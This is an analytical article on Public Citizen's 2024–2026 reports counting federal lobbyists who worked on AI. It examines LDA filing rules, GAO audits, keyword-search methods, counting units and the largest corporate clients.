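# Public Citizen's reports on the surge in corporate AI lobbying, 2024–2025

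## The reports and the lobbying filings behind them

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, published three reports between May 2024 and February 2026 on how companies try to influence US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). For two of them, it searched the disclosures that paid federal lobbyists must file, and counted the lobbyists whose filings mentioned AI and the organisations that hired them. The group's best-known figure, that about one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI at some point in 2025, comes from the newer count. The other report totals the technology sector's political donations and lobbying budgets.

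Both headcounts depend on filings under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that requires paid federal lobbyists to register and report their work. How much the counts reveal depends on what lobbyists must disclose and what the form leaves out.

### Public Citizen and its own lobbying

Public Citizen, founded in 1971, campaigns on drug prices, workplace safety, campaign finance and many other issues, partly by lobbying. In May 2024 it reported having more than 500,000 members and supporters. Branch (2025), the group's "Big Tech Accountability Advocate", told the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025 that it had more than one million.

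Public Citizen lobbies on AI, among other subjects. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 15 January and covering the last quarter of 2025, lists work in the House and Senate on AI preemption, federal measures that override or bar state laws on AI. It also lists the AI LEAD Act, a bill to penalise companies whose AI products harm people, and bills for AI "sandboxes", which let companies try out products under relaxed rules. Next to one of the sandbox bills, the SANDBOX Act, a Public Citizen lobbyist wrote "drafting opposition analysis".

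Public Citizen also employs lobbyists who work on AI, and they presumably appear in its totals on the non-corporate side. This is no reason to distrust the counts, since the filings are public and anyone can repeat the search. It matters more for the reports' conclusions, because Public Citizen was arguing for AI regulation in the same congressional offices that the companies it wrote about were lobbying.

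### The three publications

Public Citizen published its first count of AI lobbyists, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024), on 29 May 2024. It covers which corporations, trade groups and other organisations lobbied explicitly on AI from 2019 to 2023, and which parts of the federal government their lobbyists approached. Luyi Cheng was a researcher, and Mike Tanglis the research director, in Public Citizen's Congress Watch division. The report came out seven months after President Biden's executive order on AI, which assigned AI work to many federal agencies and so gave lobbyists more agencies to approach.

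*Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025) came out on 21 November 2025, according to Public Citizen's dated list of AI publications. President Trump was then preparing an executive order against state AI laws, which he signed on 11 December. Rick Claypool attributed the technology sector's rise to power under the second Trump administration mainly to money. He added up political spending by technology executives and investors in the 2024 election cycle and in 2025 to date, corporate lobbying expenses for the first three quarters of 2025, and gifts towards Trump's inauguration and White House ballroom, but he did not count lobbyists. His figures come largely from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles campaign finance and lobbying data, and the rest come from news reports and inaugural donor disclosures.

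In February 2026, Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady, another Public Citizen researcher, published a new count of AI lobbyists. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) addresses much the same question as the 2024 report and adds data centers to the search. The cover gives only the month, and the exact day isn't clear from Public Citizen's accompanying press release, *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. The report must have come out between 17 and 24 February, because its footnotes cite a web page that the researchers visited on the 17th, and Moore (2026) described it as new on the 24th in *AI Boom on K Street*, an article for the news site Sludge. The report covers six calendar years, 2020 through 2025, although its introduction gives the number as five.

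The 2024 report covers lobbying through 2023, and the 2026 report covers it through 2025, so Public Citizen's number for 2024 is in the 2026 report. The delay comes from the filing calendar, which gave lobbyists until 20 January 2026 to report on the last three months of 2025. No complete count for 2025 was possible before then.

### Who has to file

In *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, explains who counts as a lobbyist under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. A lobbyist is someone a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, unless lobbying takes up less than 20 percent of their time for that client over three months. A company vice-president who meets two senators in a quarter and otherwise runs a sales team is therefore not a lobbyist.

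Under guidance from the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives, in force since 1 January 2025, a lobbying firm must register for a client once its lobbying income from that client exceeds, or is likely to exceed, $3,500 in a quarter. An organisation that lobbies through its own staff must register once its total lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter. Both thresholds change every four years in line with consumer prices.

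Registrants file a registration form, the LD-1, with both the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate. They then file an LD-2 report every quarter, due 20 days after the quarter ends, or on the next working day if that date isn't one. For the first quarter of 2025, the Clerk's *Notices and Announcements* listed the deadline as 21 April because the 20th was a Sunday. Registrants report political contributions twice a year on a separate form, the LD-203.

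A lobbying firm with thirty clients files thirty LD-2 reports a quarter. A company that uses its own staff and also hires four outside firms appears on five reports. Researchers counting a company's lobbyists must therefore combine reports from several filers and remove the duplicates.

### Inside one LD-2 report

The US Chamber of Commerce, the business federation that ranks first among clients in both headcounts, signed its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter of that year on 20 October, the day it was due. The first page has the filer's details and space for one sum of money. After that, the form requires a separate page for each "general issue area", which the filer picks from a fixed list of three-letter codes.

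Each of these pages has a free-text field under the code for "specific lobbying issues", where the filer enters bills, regulations or topics. Below it, the filer lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies contacted, then names each person who lobbied in that issue area, with a column for certain past government jobs. The last item is any foreign entity with an interest in the matter.

AI appears on several of the Chamber's pages, including these four:

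| General issue code | Some of the AI entries in the free-text field | Lobbyists named on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology (SCI) | SANDBOX Act; federal AI Risk Management Framework | 8 |
| Telecommunications (TEC) | AI regulation, standards and research; proposed moratorium on state AI rules | 32 |
| Copyright, patent and trademark (CPT) | Possible legislation on AI and intellectual property | 33 |
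| Trade (TRD) | EU AI Act; international AI policy | 53 |

On the telecommunications page, the Chamber reported contacting the House, the Senate and 20 executive bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and NASA. On the science page, it reported contacting only Congress, the Commerce and State departments, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and three White House bodies.

None of the four codes is specific to AI, because the list had no AI code. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the filers in their data all chose a broader category and wrote AI into the free text. There is no sign that this has changed. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, put its AI work under "Science/Technology" and "Government Issues". Filers were still using older codes such as "Computer Industry" for AI in July. OpenSecrets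 can rank tax or defense lobbying by code, but finding AI lobbying requires a keyword search of the text.

### What the form leaves out

The form has no field for the filer's position. One of the Chamber's entries lists a proposed "10-year moratorium on enforcement of state and local AI-specific regulations" without indicating whether the Chamber supported it. The trial lawyers listed the same moratorium, as did Public Citizen, which opposed it and called it the "AI Preemption Issue". A keyword search returns all three organisations regardless of their positions.

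The form also has no field for how long lobbyists spent on an issue. Public Citizen's lobbyists volunteer some of this in their free text, which lists half-hour calls with named congressional offices about a bill on rulemaking. Few readers of the Chamber's filing could tell whether its lobbyists spent an afternoon or most of the quarter on AI.

Counting AI lobbyists is also difficult because the form links each lobbyist to a page, and a page can cover many subjects. The Chamber's trade page names 53 people. Its free text runs from the EU AI Act to shipbuilding fees, Russian sovereign debt and an agreement on fresh tomatoes from Mexico, and there is no way to tell which of the 53 dealt with AI. The same two dozen names also appear on the pages for taxes, retirement, torts and small business, which suggests a standing team that the Chamber lists almost everywhere. The eight people on the science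 page are probably closer to what most readers imagine an AI lobbyist to be, though even that page includes quantum technology and science funding.

Money is just as hard to assign. Each LD-2 gives one figure, rounded to the nearest $10,000, for all the lobbying it covers. In a quarterly report from October 2024, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) reported $14.75 million. The American Association for Justice reported $1.48 million for a quarter in which it also lobbied on asbestos, weedkiller and college athletes. Neither sum can be split by issue to get a figure for AI, which is why the lobbying total in Claypool's report covers technology companies' lobbying on all issues. The two sums are also not strictly comparable, since filers may choose among three accounting methods. The Chamber used a tax-code definition of lobbying, and the Association used the LDA's own.

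Some influence never appears in an LD-2. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists paid influencers, strategic advice from former lawmakers, public relations, polling and paid grassroots campaigns as largely exempt from disclosure. Tanglis and O’Grady give an example from electricity policy. A consulting firm owned by a former chairman of the federal energy regulator represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in the stakeholder process of PJM. PJM runs the wholesale power market for all or part of 13 states and Washington DC. The firm's work there bears directly on how data centers get their power, but it does not appear in lobbying data.

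### How reliably lobbyists file

The LDA requires GAO to audit compliance every year. For its 19th review, published on 30 June 2026, GAO drew a random sample of 101 LD-2 reports from the third quarter of 2024 through the second quarter of 2025, interviewed the lobbyists and asked for paperwork to back up what they had filed. GAO then estimated, for reports with at least $5,000 of income or expenses, how often the paperwork confirmed each element in full:

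| Element of the LD-2 | Reports with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| Issue area codes | 87% |
| Lobbying of the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbying of the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for federal agencies. GAO concludes that most lobbyists comply, and its figures support this. The figures are slightly less reassuring for Public Citizen's headcount, which relies most on the names of individual lobbyists, because those names were documented least often. For 11 percent of reports, the lobbyists could document only some of the people listed, and for about 10 percent, none. The law does not require lobbyists to keep these records, so a missing record does not prove that a name is wrong. GAO's published results also cover the issue codes but not the free text, so they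 do not directly measure how accurately filers report work on AI.

The filings are less reliable on lobbyists' past government jobs, which GAO estimated that 22 percent of reports may have failed to disclose properly. This is a concern for anyone who uses the filings to study the revolving door between government and industry, but it affects a simple headcount much less. Filers amended nine of the 101 reports after GAO contacted them. GAO also found that it had miscalculated some results for 2016 to 2024, including those on issue codes and individual lobbyists, and published corrections that did not change its general conclusion.

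The audit starts from reports that lobbyists have filed. The law does not require GAO to look for organisations that failed to register, or to establish whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. Enforcement likewise concentrates on registered lobbyists who miss a filing. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, House and Senate officials referred 12,391 missing LD-2 and contribution reports to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, and by December 2025 lobbyists had filed about 46 percent of them. According to that office, many of the unresolved cases concern contribution reports from people who no longer lobby for the firm involved.

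## How Public Citizen counted AI lobbyists

The form has no code for AI, so Public Citizen had to find AI lobbying by searching the free text of the filings. It followed roughly the same steps for its 2024 and 2026 headcounts but used different search terms, and the headline figures measure different things.

### Searching the filings

Cheng and Tanglis gathered all House lobbying disclosures from 2019 to 2023 and kept those that listed AI or a related keyword among the issues. Tanglis and O'Grady ran a broader search of House data from 2020 to 2025.

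| | 2024 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI itself | "artificial intelligence", "(AI)" | Artificial intelligence and variations such as "AI" and "A.I."; large language model |
| Related technology | "autonomous", "facial recognition" | Autonomous vehicles and systems; facial recognition |
| Infrastructure | None | Data centers |

The published keyword lists may be incomplete. The 2024 report introduces its keywords with "included", and the 2026 report refers to "a handful of other AI terms" but names only two. Any missing terms probably matter little, since 90 percent of the AI lobbyists in the 2025 count were identified by the term "artificial intelligence" or a variation of it.

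Keyword searches also return filings that have nothing to do with AI. "Autonomous", for example, is part of the official name of Xinjiang, the Chinese region that US rules on forced labour focus on. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier searched the filings for work on federal preemption of state AI laws, and nearly all the matches from before mid-2025 concerned financial institutions. Cheng and Tanglis removed false matches from their data but don't explain how, or say how many they found. The 2026 report does not mention removing false matches.

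Tanglis and O'Grady also combined some subsidiaries with their parent companies, which lowers the number of clients. They counted Waymo's lobbying as Google's and Red Hat's as IBM's.

Counting each lobbyist once requires recognising the same person across many filings. Without a reliable identifier, researchers may count someone listed as "Robert" in one filing and "Bob" in another as two people. According to the Office of the Clerk's *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists* (2025), House and Senate staff were still working on a redesigned disclosure system in July 2025. Neither report explains how Public Citizen matched names. Name matching also affects the "one in four" figure, which divides Public Citizen's count by OpenSecrets' total of 13,699 federal lobbyists. If OpenSecrets removed more duplicates than Public Citizen did, the share is slightly too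 high.

### Clients, people and pairs

Public Citizen measures AI lobbying by counting clients, individual lobbyists and lobbyist–client pairs. A client is an organisation that lobbied on AI, through its own staff or a hired firm. An individual lobbyist is one person, however many clients they have. A lobbyist–client pair is one person working for one client, and it counts once a year even if the work continues through all four quarters.

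Cheng and Tanglis give the example of one person whom both Apple and Oracle hire. That makes two clients, one individual lobbyist and two pairs. Suppose that Apple also has a second lobbyist, and that the business then grows in one of two ways:

| Situation | Clients | Individual lobbyists | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Oracle share a lobbyist, and Apple has a second one | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The shared lobbyist also takes on a bank, a hospital and an airline | 5 | 2 | 6 |
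| Instead, Oracle hires three more people | 2 | 5 | 6 |

A count of lobbyists misses growth when the same lobbyists take on more clients, and a count of clients misses growth when the same clients hire more lobbyists. The number of lobbyist-client pairs rises in both cases, which is why Tanglis and O'Grady consider it the better measure of changes in activity. Pairs do pick up more of the hiring, but they don't measure effort any better than the other two units, because a firm that lists ten people for one client adds ten pairs even if one of them did nearly all the work.

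In Public Citizen's data, the average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. The number of lobbyist-client pairs therefore grew faster over those three years (265 percent) than the number of lobbyists (168 percent).

### Why the two headlines don't compare

Public Citizen reported in 2024 that organisations had sent "more than 3,400 lobbyists" to lobby on AI in 2023, and in 2026 that they had sent "more than 3,500 lobbyists" in 2025. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that AI lobbying had barely grown in two years.

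The 2023 figure counts pairs. There were 3,410 of them, involving 2,136 people. The 2025 figure counts people, 3,570 of them, who made up 6,110 pairs. Tanglis and O’Grady also recalculated 2023 with their own method, which allows a proper comparison:

| 2026 method | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 594 | 1,024 | 72% |
| Individual lobbyists | 2,210 | 3,570 | 62% |
| Pairs | 3,555 | 6,110 | 72% |

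Both reports explain their units, but both also use "lobbyists" to mean lobbyist-client pairs. The opening pages of the 2026 report give numbers of people, but the later statement that clients "hired 1,672 lobbyists" in 2022 refers to pairs, as do the totals for corporate and non-corporate lobbyists. For any single client the two counts are the same, so the US Chamber of Commerce's 91 lobbyists are 91 people.

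### What adding data centers changed

Tanglis and O’Grady warn in a footnote that their figures for earlier years are higher than those in the 2024 report because they added data centers to the search. The two reports overlap for four years:

| Year | Clients, 2024 report | Clients, 2026 report | Pairs, 2024 report | Pairs, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 297 | 315 | 1,619 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 262 | 283 | 1,535 | 1,617 |
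| 2022 | 272 | 304 | 1,552 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 566 | 594 | 3,410 | 3,555 |

Unlike the first count, the second included organisations that lobbied on data centers in 2023 without mentioning AI or self-driving vehicles. It has 28 more clients for that year, but this is a net figure, because merging subsidiaries lowers the total and any other new search terms raise it. It also has 74 more lobbyists, which is the same as the number of people who lobbied on data centers in 2023. If those people account for the whole increase, none of them also lobbied on AI that year, but the match may be a coincidence.

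The revision has little effect on the increase from 2022 to 2023, when the number of pairs rose 120 percent by the old method and 113 percent by the new one. It affects recent growth more. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of data-center lobbyists rose by 253, from 153 to 406, while the total rose by 469. Many of the data-center lobbyists probably mentioned AI too, so the new search term didn't add all 253 to the total, but a search without it would have shown slower growth.

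### Lobbying that the search misses

Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that any keyword search will undercount. For example, it would miss a filer who lobbied on data centers but wrote only "energy infrastructure", a phrase they considered too broad to use as a search term.

Semiconductor lobbying raises the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) describes work that the law firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck did for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The firm disclosed issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Whether Nvidia may sell AI chips to China is one of the main disputes in AI policy, but that wording contains none of Public Citizen's published search terms. Nvidia is still in the 2025 count because its other entries mention AI, but a smaller company with only one, similarly vague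 entry would be left out.

The form's instructions limit this kind of omission. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Page Two*, which covers the LD-2's issue pages, tells filers to "BE SPECIFIC" and to give a bill's number, title and relevant sections. Compliance varies, as the entry for Nvidia shows.

### Lobbyists that the search should perhaps leave out

Tanglis and O'Grady count someone as an AI lobbyist for the whole year based on a single mention of AI in one quarter. They say so openly and note that the people they count also lobby on many other issues.

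The form lists lobbyists by page, not by entry, so the count can also include lobbyists who did no work on AI. The House instructions don't apply the 20 percent threshold to the names on a page, so a registered lobbyist who spent an hour on broadband belongs on the same telecommunications page as a colleague who spent the quarter on AI.

In a typical case from Cainhillier, Microsoft paid West Front Strategies, a Washington firm, $60,000 for the work of three lobbyists in the last quarter of 2024. One entry in the firm's report lists AI together with cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and the law on online platforms' liability for user posts. Public Citizen would count all three as AI lobbyists for Microsoft, though any of them might have spent the quarter on privacy.

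The problem would be worse if Public Citizen had counted everyone named anywhere in a filing that mentions AI, but neither report makes clear whether it did. Cheng and Tanglis describe collecting "lobbying activities that included keywords", which suggests that they counted only the people on the page containing a keyword.

Overcounting probably distorts the share of lobbyists who really work on AI more than undercounting does. Filings routinely list many lobbyists, and most organisations with a serious interest in AI will mention it somewhere in a year of filings. The 3,570 figure is best read as the number of people whose listed work included AI, a much broader group than AI specialists.

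### Old work under a new name

A steady rate of overcounting would not affect the trend, but the trend would be misleading if lobbyists had started adding "AI" to descriptions of work they were already doing. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology lobbying group whose partners include OpenAI and Apple, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who had lobbied on technology policy had "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist. The forum commenter fergus argyll objected to Public Citizen's count on the same grounds in *fergus argyll's shortform*, writing that "everyone started putting the word AI everywhere in 2023".

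Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the number of all federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Unless turnover was very high, much of the growth must have come from existing lobbyists who added AI to their filings. Some of them had new work. Greta Joynes, who chairs Brownstein's technology practice, told Bloomberg Government that she had not been talking about AI issues two years earlier and now did so every day. Others may have changed only the wording of their filings, and a keyword count can't separate the two groups.

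Public Citizen's choice of search terms reduces the risk of mistaking relabeled work for new AI lobbying. Its search already included autonomous vehicles and facial recognition in 2020, so a carmaker that began to call its self-driving work "AI" in 2023 would already have been counted. But a company that switched from "machine learning" or "algorithms" to "AI" might look like a newcomer, because neither term is on the published lists.

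Researchers could test Kovacevich's objection by comparing what the same clients wrote before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If their bills and topics stayed the same and only the label changed, he would be largely right. Public Citizen didn't report such a comparison.

### Which agencies the lobbyists contacted

In the 2024 report, Cheng and Tanglis also counted lobbyists by the part of government they approached. The White House ranked first among executive bodies, with 1,117. Cheng and Tanglis grouped agencies under their parent departments and counted each lobbyist–client pair once per department. A lobbyist whose client reported contacting both the Department of Health and Human Services and the Medicare agency inside it therefore counts once.

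The form can't support the claim that 1,117 lobbyists went to the White House about AI. Each page lists the agencies that the firm or organisation as a whole contacted on the general issue area. It doesn't show which lobbyists contacted which agency, or whether the contact was about AI.

The 2024 rule can inflate the agency figures. The Chamber's telecommunications page, for example, lists 32 lobbyists and includes NASA among the agencies contacted. All 32 would count as having lobbied NASA on an AI-related issue, even if only one of them had called the agency, once, about satellites. The figures are better evidence of where organisations with an interest in AI lobby than of how many people discussed AI there. Tanglis and O'Grady did not repeat the agency count in 2026.

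### Deciding which clients are corporate

Public Citizen puts the corporate share of AI lobbying at 85 percent for 2023 and 82 percent for 2025, measured in pairs. The filings have no corporate category, so the researchers classified the clients themselves. Cheng and Tanglis define corporate interests by example, as corporations and "corporate-aligned trade groups". In the 2026 report, non-corporate clients include unions, academic institutions and advocacy groups.

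Classifying hospitals takes judgment, and a nonprofit hospital could be counted as non-corporate while its trade association is counted as corporate. The 2024 report treats the Mayo Clinic and The New York and Presbyterian Hospital as non-corporate, but cautions that Mayo has an AI partnership with Google. In the 2026 report, Tanglis and O'Grady describe all 30 of the largest clients as corporations or corporate trade groups. One of the 30 is the American Hospital Association, which represents many nonprofit hospitals.

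Judging by the industry table in the 2024 report, companies and their trade groups dominate however the borderline clients are classified. The five categories that sound least corporate (advocacy, education, labor unions, research and government) account for 700 of the 3,410 pairs, or 21 percent. Only about 15 percent of all pairs were counted as non-corporate, so Cheng and Tanglis must have classified some clients in those categories as corporate. If all 700 pairs were counted as non-corporate, the corporate share would still be about 79 percent.

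Outsiders can't check the individual decisions, because Public Citizen published no dataset with either report. The footnotes link to filings for the largest clients, but according to a note in the 2026 report, these show only that the client lobbied on AI, not how many lobbyists it had. Reproducing the totals from the public filings would require the full list of terms, the rules for matching names and the list of corporate clients. The web version of Tanglis and O'Grady gives the growth in data-center lobbyists since 2022 as 449 percent, but the PDF gives the correct figure of 497 percent, an increase from 68 to 406.

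### Counts by OpenSecrets and Bloomberg Government

OpenSecrets counts organisations that lobby on AI, so its figures are comparable to Public Citizen's client counts. It found 458 in 2023 and 648 in 2024, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports 460 for 2023, an increase of more than 190 percent, which implies fewer than 160 organisations in 2022. Public Citizen counted 304 clients in 2022, 594 in 2023 and 821 in 2024.

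The gap comes at least partly from the search terms. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, OpenSecrets searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", but not for self-driving vehicles, facial recognition or data centers. Public Citizen's count was almost twice as high in 2022, when fewer filers used the term AI, but only about a quarter higher in 2024. OpenSecrets' count therefore grew faster, roughly quadrupling in two years, while Public Citizen's count of clients less than tripled. This difference could mean that part of the surge came from existing filers starting to use the term AI, but newcomers who used it from the start would produce the same pattern.

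Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, estimates in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. The estimate is the total income that firms reported on filings containing at least one of about three dozen keywords, including "robotics", "big data" and "GPU", but not "data center".

The estimate is too high in that it counts payments in full even when they covered other issues, because the filings don't split income by issue. Microsoft's $60,000 payment to West Front, for example, is included in full, although the filing also covered antitrust and patents. The estimate is too low in that it leaves out filings by organisations that lobby through their own staff, so the Chamber of Commerce, which Public Citizen ranked first among clients, adds nothing to the total through its own filings.

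Lobbying firms' revenue from AI-related work has risen along with the number of AI lobbyists. The firms earned almost $420 million from this work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it since the start of 2023. From 2019 to 2022 they averaged about $30 million a year, less than a quarter of what they earned in 2025. Bloomberg Government's keywords include "machine learning" and other older terms, so the increase can't be explained by lobbyists switching from those terms to "AI". Some of it could still come from technology lobbyists who added AI to filings on privacy or antitrust.

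The sources agree less about the most recent growth. Public Citizen's client count rose by a quarter between 2024 and 2025, and Bloomberg Government found that firms' AI income in the last three months of 2025 was 38 percent higher than a year earlier. But the Financial Times, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*, counted more than 500 organisations in the first half of 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024. The growth may have come mostly in the second half of 2025, or from data centers, which only Public Citizen is known to have included.

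Bloomberg Government's figures don't form a consistent series either. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million reported as a record in the earlier analysis for the last quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government may have changed its search between analyses, so the 2026 figure should not be added to the earlier series.

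## What the reports found about companies, trade groups and industries

AI lobbying changed little between 2019 and 2022, jumped in 2023 and has grown every year since. Tanglis and O’Grady's figures, which all use the 2026 method, start in 2020:

| Year | Clients | Individual lobbyists | Lobbyist–client pairs | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,311 | 1,669 | 11% |
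| 2021 | 283 | 1,269 | 1,617 | 10% |
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 | 11% |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 | 17% |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 | 24% |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 | 26% |

The number of people grew by 878 (66 percent) in 2023, 891 (40 percent) in 2024 and 469 (15 percent) in 2025. The growth rate fell in 2024 because the starting total was larger, but in 2025 fewer people were added as well.

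Growth in the number of lobbyist-client pairs did not slow in the same way. The total rose by 1,318 in 2025, slightly more than the 1,237 added the year before, because the average AI lobbyist had about 1.7 AI clients, up from 1.5. Demand for AI lobbying was still growing quickly in 2025, but more of the work went to existing AI lobbyists.

The "one in four" headline comes from the last column. Tanglis and O'Grady give the 2025 share as 25 percent in a heading and 26 percent in their table, and 26 is correct. They also point out that AI, with 3,570 lobbyists, would come fourth among the issue areas that OpenSecrets ranks, behind the federal budget, taxes and health. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, since the same person may count towards both AI and taxes.

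### Mostly new clients

The number of client-lobbyist pairs rose by 265 percent between 2022 and 2025, mostly because the number of clients grew from 304 to 1,024. The average number of lobbyists per client rose only from about 5.5 to 6.0. If it had stayed at 5.5, the number of pairs would still have risen by 237 percent. The average rose only in 2023 and has been roughly flat since.

OpenSecrets' data show the same pattern for the first year of the surge. Cheng and Tanglis cite its finding that more than 330 of the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 had not done so in 2022. OpenSecrets counted about 460 organisations in total that year, so roughly seven in ten were new to AI lobbying. Many of these had lobbied on other subjects for years. Oprysko reported that over 100 newcomers hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026.

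Although the average stayed flat, established clients may have expanded their teams while small newcomers with two or three lobbyists pulled the average back down. Some of the largest clients did expand theirs.

### The largest clients

Public Citizen ranked clients by their number of AI lobbyists in both reports. This table combines the top ten of 2023 with Meta and Google, which entered the top ten by 2025:

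| Client | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | 81 | 91 |
| Intuit | 64 | 51 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 63 |
| Business Roundtable | 42 | 42 |
| Amazon | 35 | 48 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | 33 | 45 |
| Adobe | 31 | 48 |
| American Property Casualty Insurance Association | 30 | 28 or fewer |
| General Motors | 30 | 28 or fewer |
| Verizon | 29 | 28 or fewer |
| Meta | 29 or fewer | 55 |
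| Google | 29 or fewer | 45 |

The 2023 figures come from a narrower search that left out data centers, so some of the increases may be slightly too large. Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, fell from 64 to 51 even though the later search was wider.

Large technology companies moved up the ranking, and an insurance group, a carmaker and a telephone company dropped out of the top 30. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, had 44 lobbyists in 2025, one fewer than Google. The chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices had 43, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had 42. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, had 38, Netflix and the medical device maker Medtronic each had 30, and Walmart had 28.

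OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so each had at most 28 AI lobbyists. Yet Oprysko names both among the biggest spenders on AI lobbying in early 2026. Organisations that list large teams rank higher by headcount, but AI developers can spend heavily without listing many lobbyists.

The Chamber had 95 in-house lobbyists in 2025, the most of any organisation, according to Legis1, a site that compiles lobbying filings. If its 91 AI lobbyists are all on staff, they make up nearly the whole team, and the Chamber would probably lead a ranking on almost any subject it mentioned in its filings. Similarly, Cheng and Tanglis found that 15 of the 20 organisations that spent the most on federal lobbying in 2023 lobbied on AI.

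### Corporate and non-corporate lobbying

Corporate interests accounted for 5,016 pairs in 2025, or 82 percent, against 1,094 for everyone else. Their share was down from 85 percent in 2023 because non-corporate lobbying grew faster. The first report counted 3,410 pairs in 2023, of which about 510 were non-corporate. That number roughly doubled in two years, while the corporate number rose by about 70 percent. Corporate pairs still outnumbered the rest by more than four and a half to one in 2025, and their lead had widened by about 1,500 pairs. The comparisons with 2023 are approximate because the search terms changed.

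The corporate share is higher among the largest clients than among all clients. In 2023, five of the top 50 clients were non-corporate: two hospitals, the labour federation AFL-CIO, the National Fair Housing Alliance, and AARP, which represents older Americans. None of the five was in the top ten. In 2025, 91 of the top 100 clients were corporate.

### Which industries lobbied

Cheng and Tanglis sorted the clients of 2023 into 17 industries. These nine had the most pairs:

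| Industry, 2023 | Clients | Pairs | Pairs per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech | 99 | 699 | 7.1 |
| Advocacy | 63 | 425 | 6.7 |
| Financial services | 53 | 383 | 7.2 |
| Transportation | 52 | 285 | 5.5 |
| Manufacturing | 28 | 237 | 8.5 |
| Media | 43 | 235 | 5.5 |
| Healthcare | 28 | 179 | 6.4 |
| Defense and security | 30 | 168 | 5.6 |
| Education | 53 | 156 | 2.9 |

Technology companies were the largest group of clients but made up only 99 of the 566, or 17.5 percent. Cheng and Tanglis give the share as 16 percent. They also rank transportation, which lobbied heavily on self-driving vehicles, sixth by number of clients, but their table puts it fifth. Neither error changes the finding that most clients came from outside the technology industry. Education had as many clients as financial services but well under half as many lobbyists.

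For 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady switched to the Global Industry Classification Standard, which investors use to group companies, and applied it only to corporate clients. Software and services came first, with 200 clients and 1,448 pairs. Media and entertainment followed with 54 clients and 434 pairs, and financial services had 58 clients and 382 pairs.

Most of these figures are not comparable with those in the 2023 table because the categories differ. Financial services had 383 pairs in 2023 and 382 in 2025, but the 2025 category leaves out banks and insurers, which have their own categories. Media and entertainment now includes Meta and Google alongside Netflix and News Corp.

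Tanglis and O'Grady also misdescribe their figure for software. They put the industry at 30 percent of "total AI lobbyists", which Public Citizen's press release repeated as "all AI lobbyists", but software's 1,448 is only 24 percent of 6,110. The researchers seem to have calculated the percentages from corporate clients alone, as in the accompanying chart. Media's 9 percent and finance's 8 percent both fit the 5,016 corporate pairs, but software makes up 29 percent of them. A base of about 4,800 would fit all three figures, so the researchers may have left out some corporate pairs or divided by the 2024 total of 4,792.

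Tanglis and O'Grady also conclude that most AI lobbying comes from companies outside the traditional tech sector. This appears to be right, though it is harder to check because they didn't publish the numbers behind most of the chart's bars. The chart places computer hardware and semiconductors below financial services, so each had at most 382 pairs. If both had that many, their combined total with software, Meta, Google and Amazon would be 2,360 pairs, or 47 percent of the corporate total. A broader definition of tech that included venture capital firms, for example, could reverse the result.

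### Defense companies

In 2023, 30 defense clients had 168 lobbyists working on AI. In 2025, Tanglis and O'Grady counted 57 clients and 259 lobbyists, this time drawing defense-related companies from several industries, including software. Defense's share of all pairs fell from about 5 percent to 4, so defense lobbying grew more slowly than AI lobbying as a whole, even though the 2025 definition looks broader.

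Anduril Industries, which builds drones and other autonomous weapons, was already among the top 20 clients in 2023 and had the most lobbyists in the group in 2025, with 35. Palantir, whose software the military and police use for surveillance and other work, had 16, and L3Harris, an older contractor, had six.

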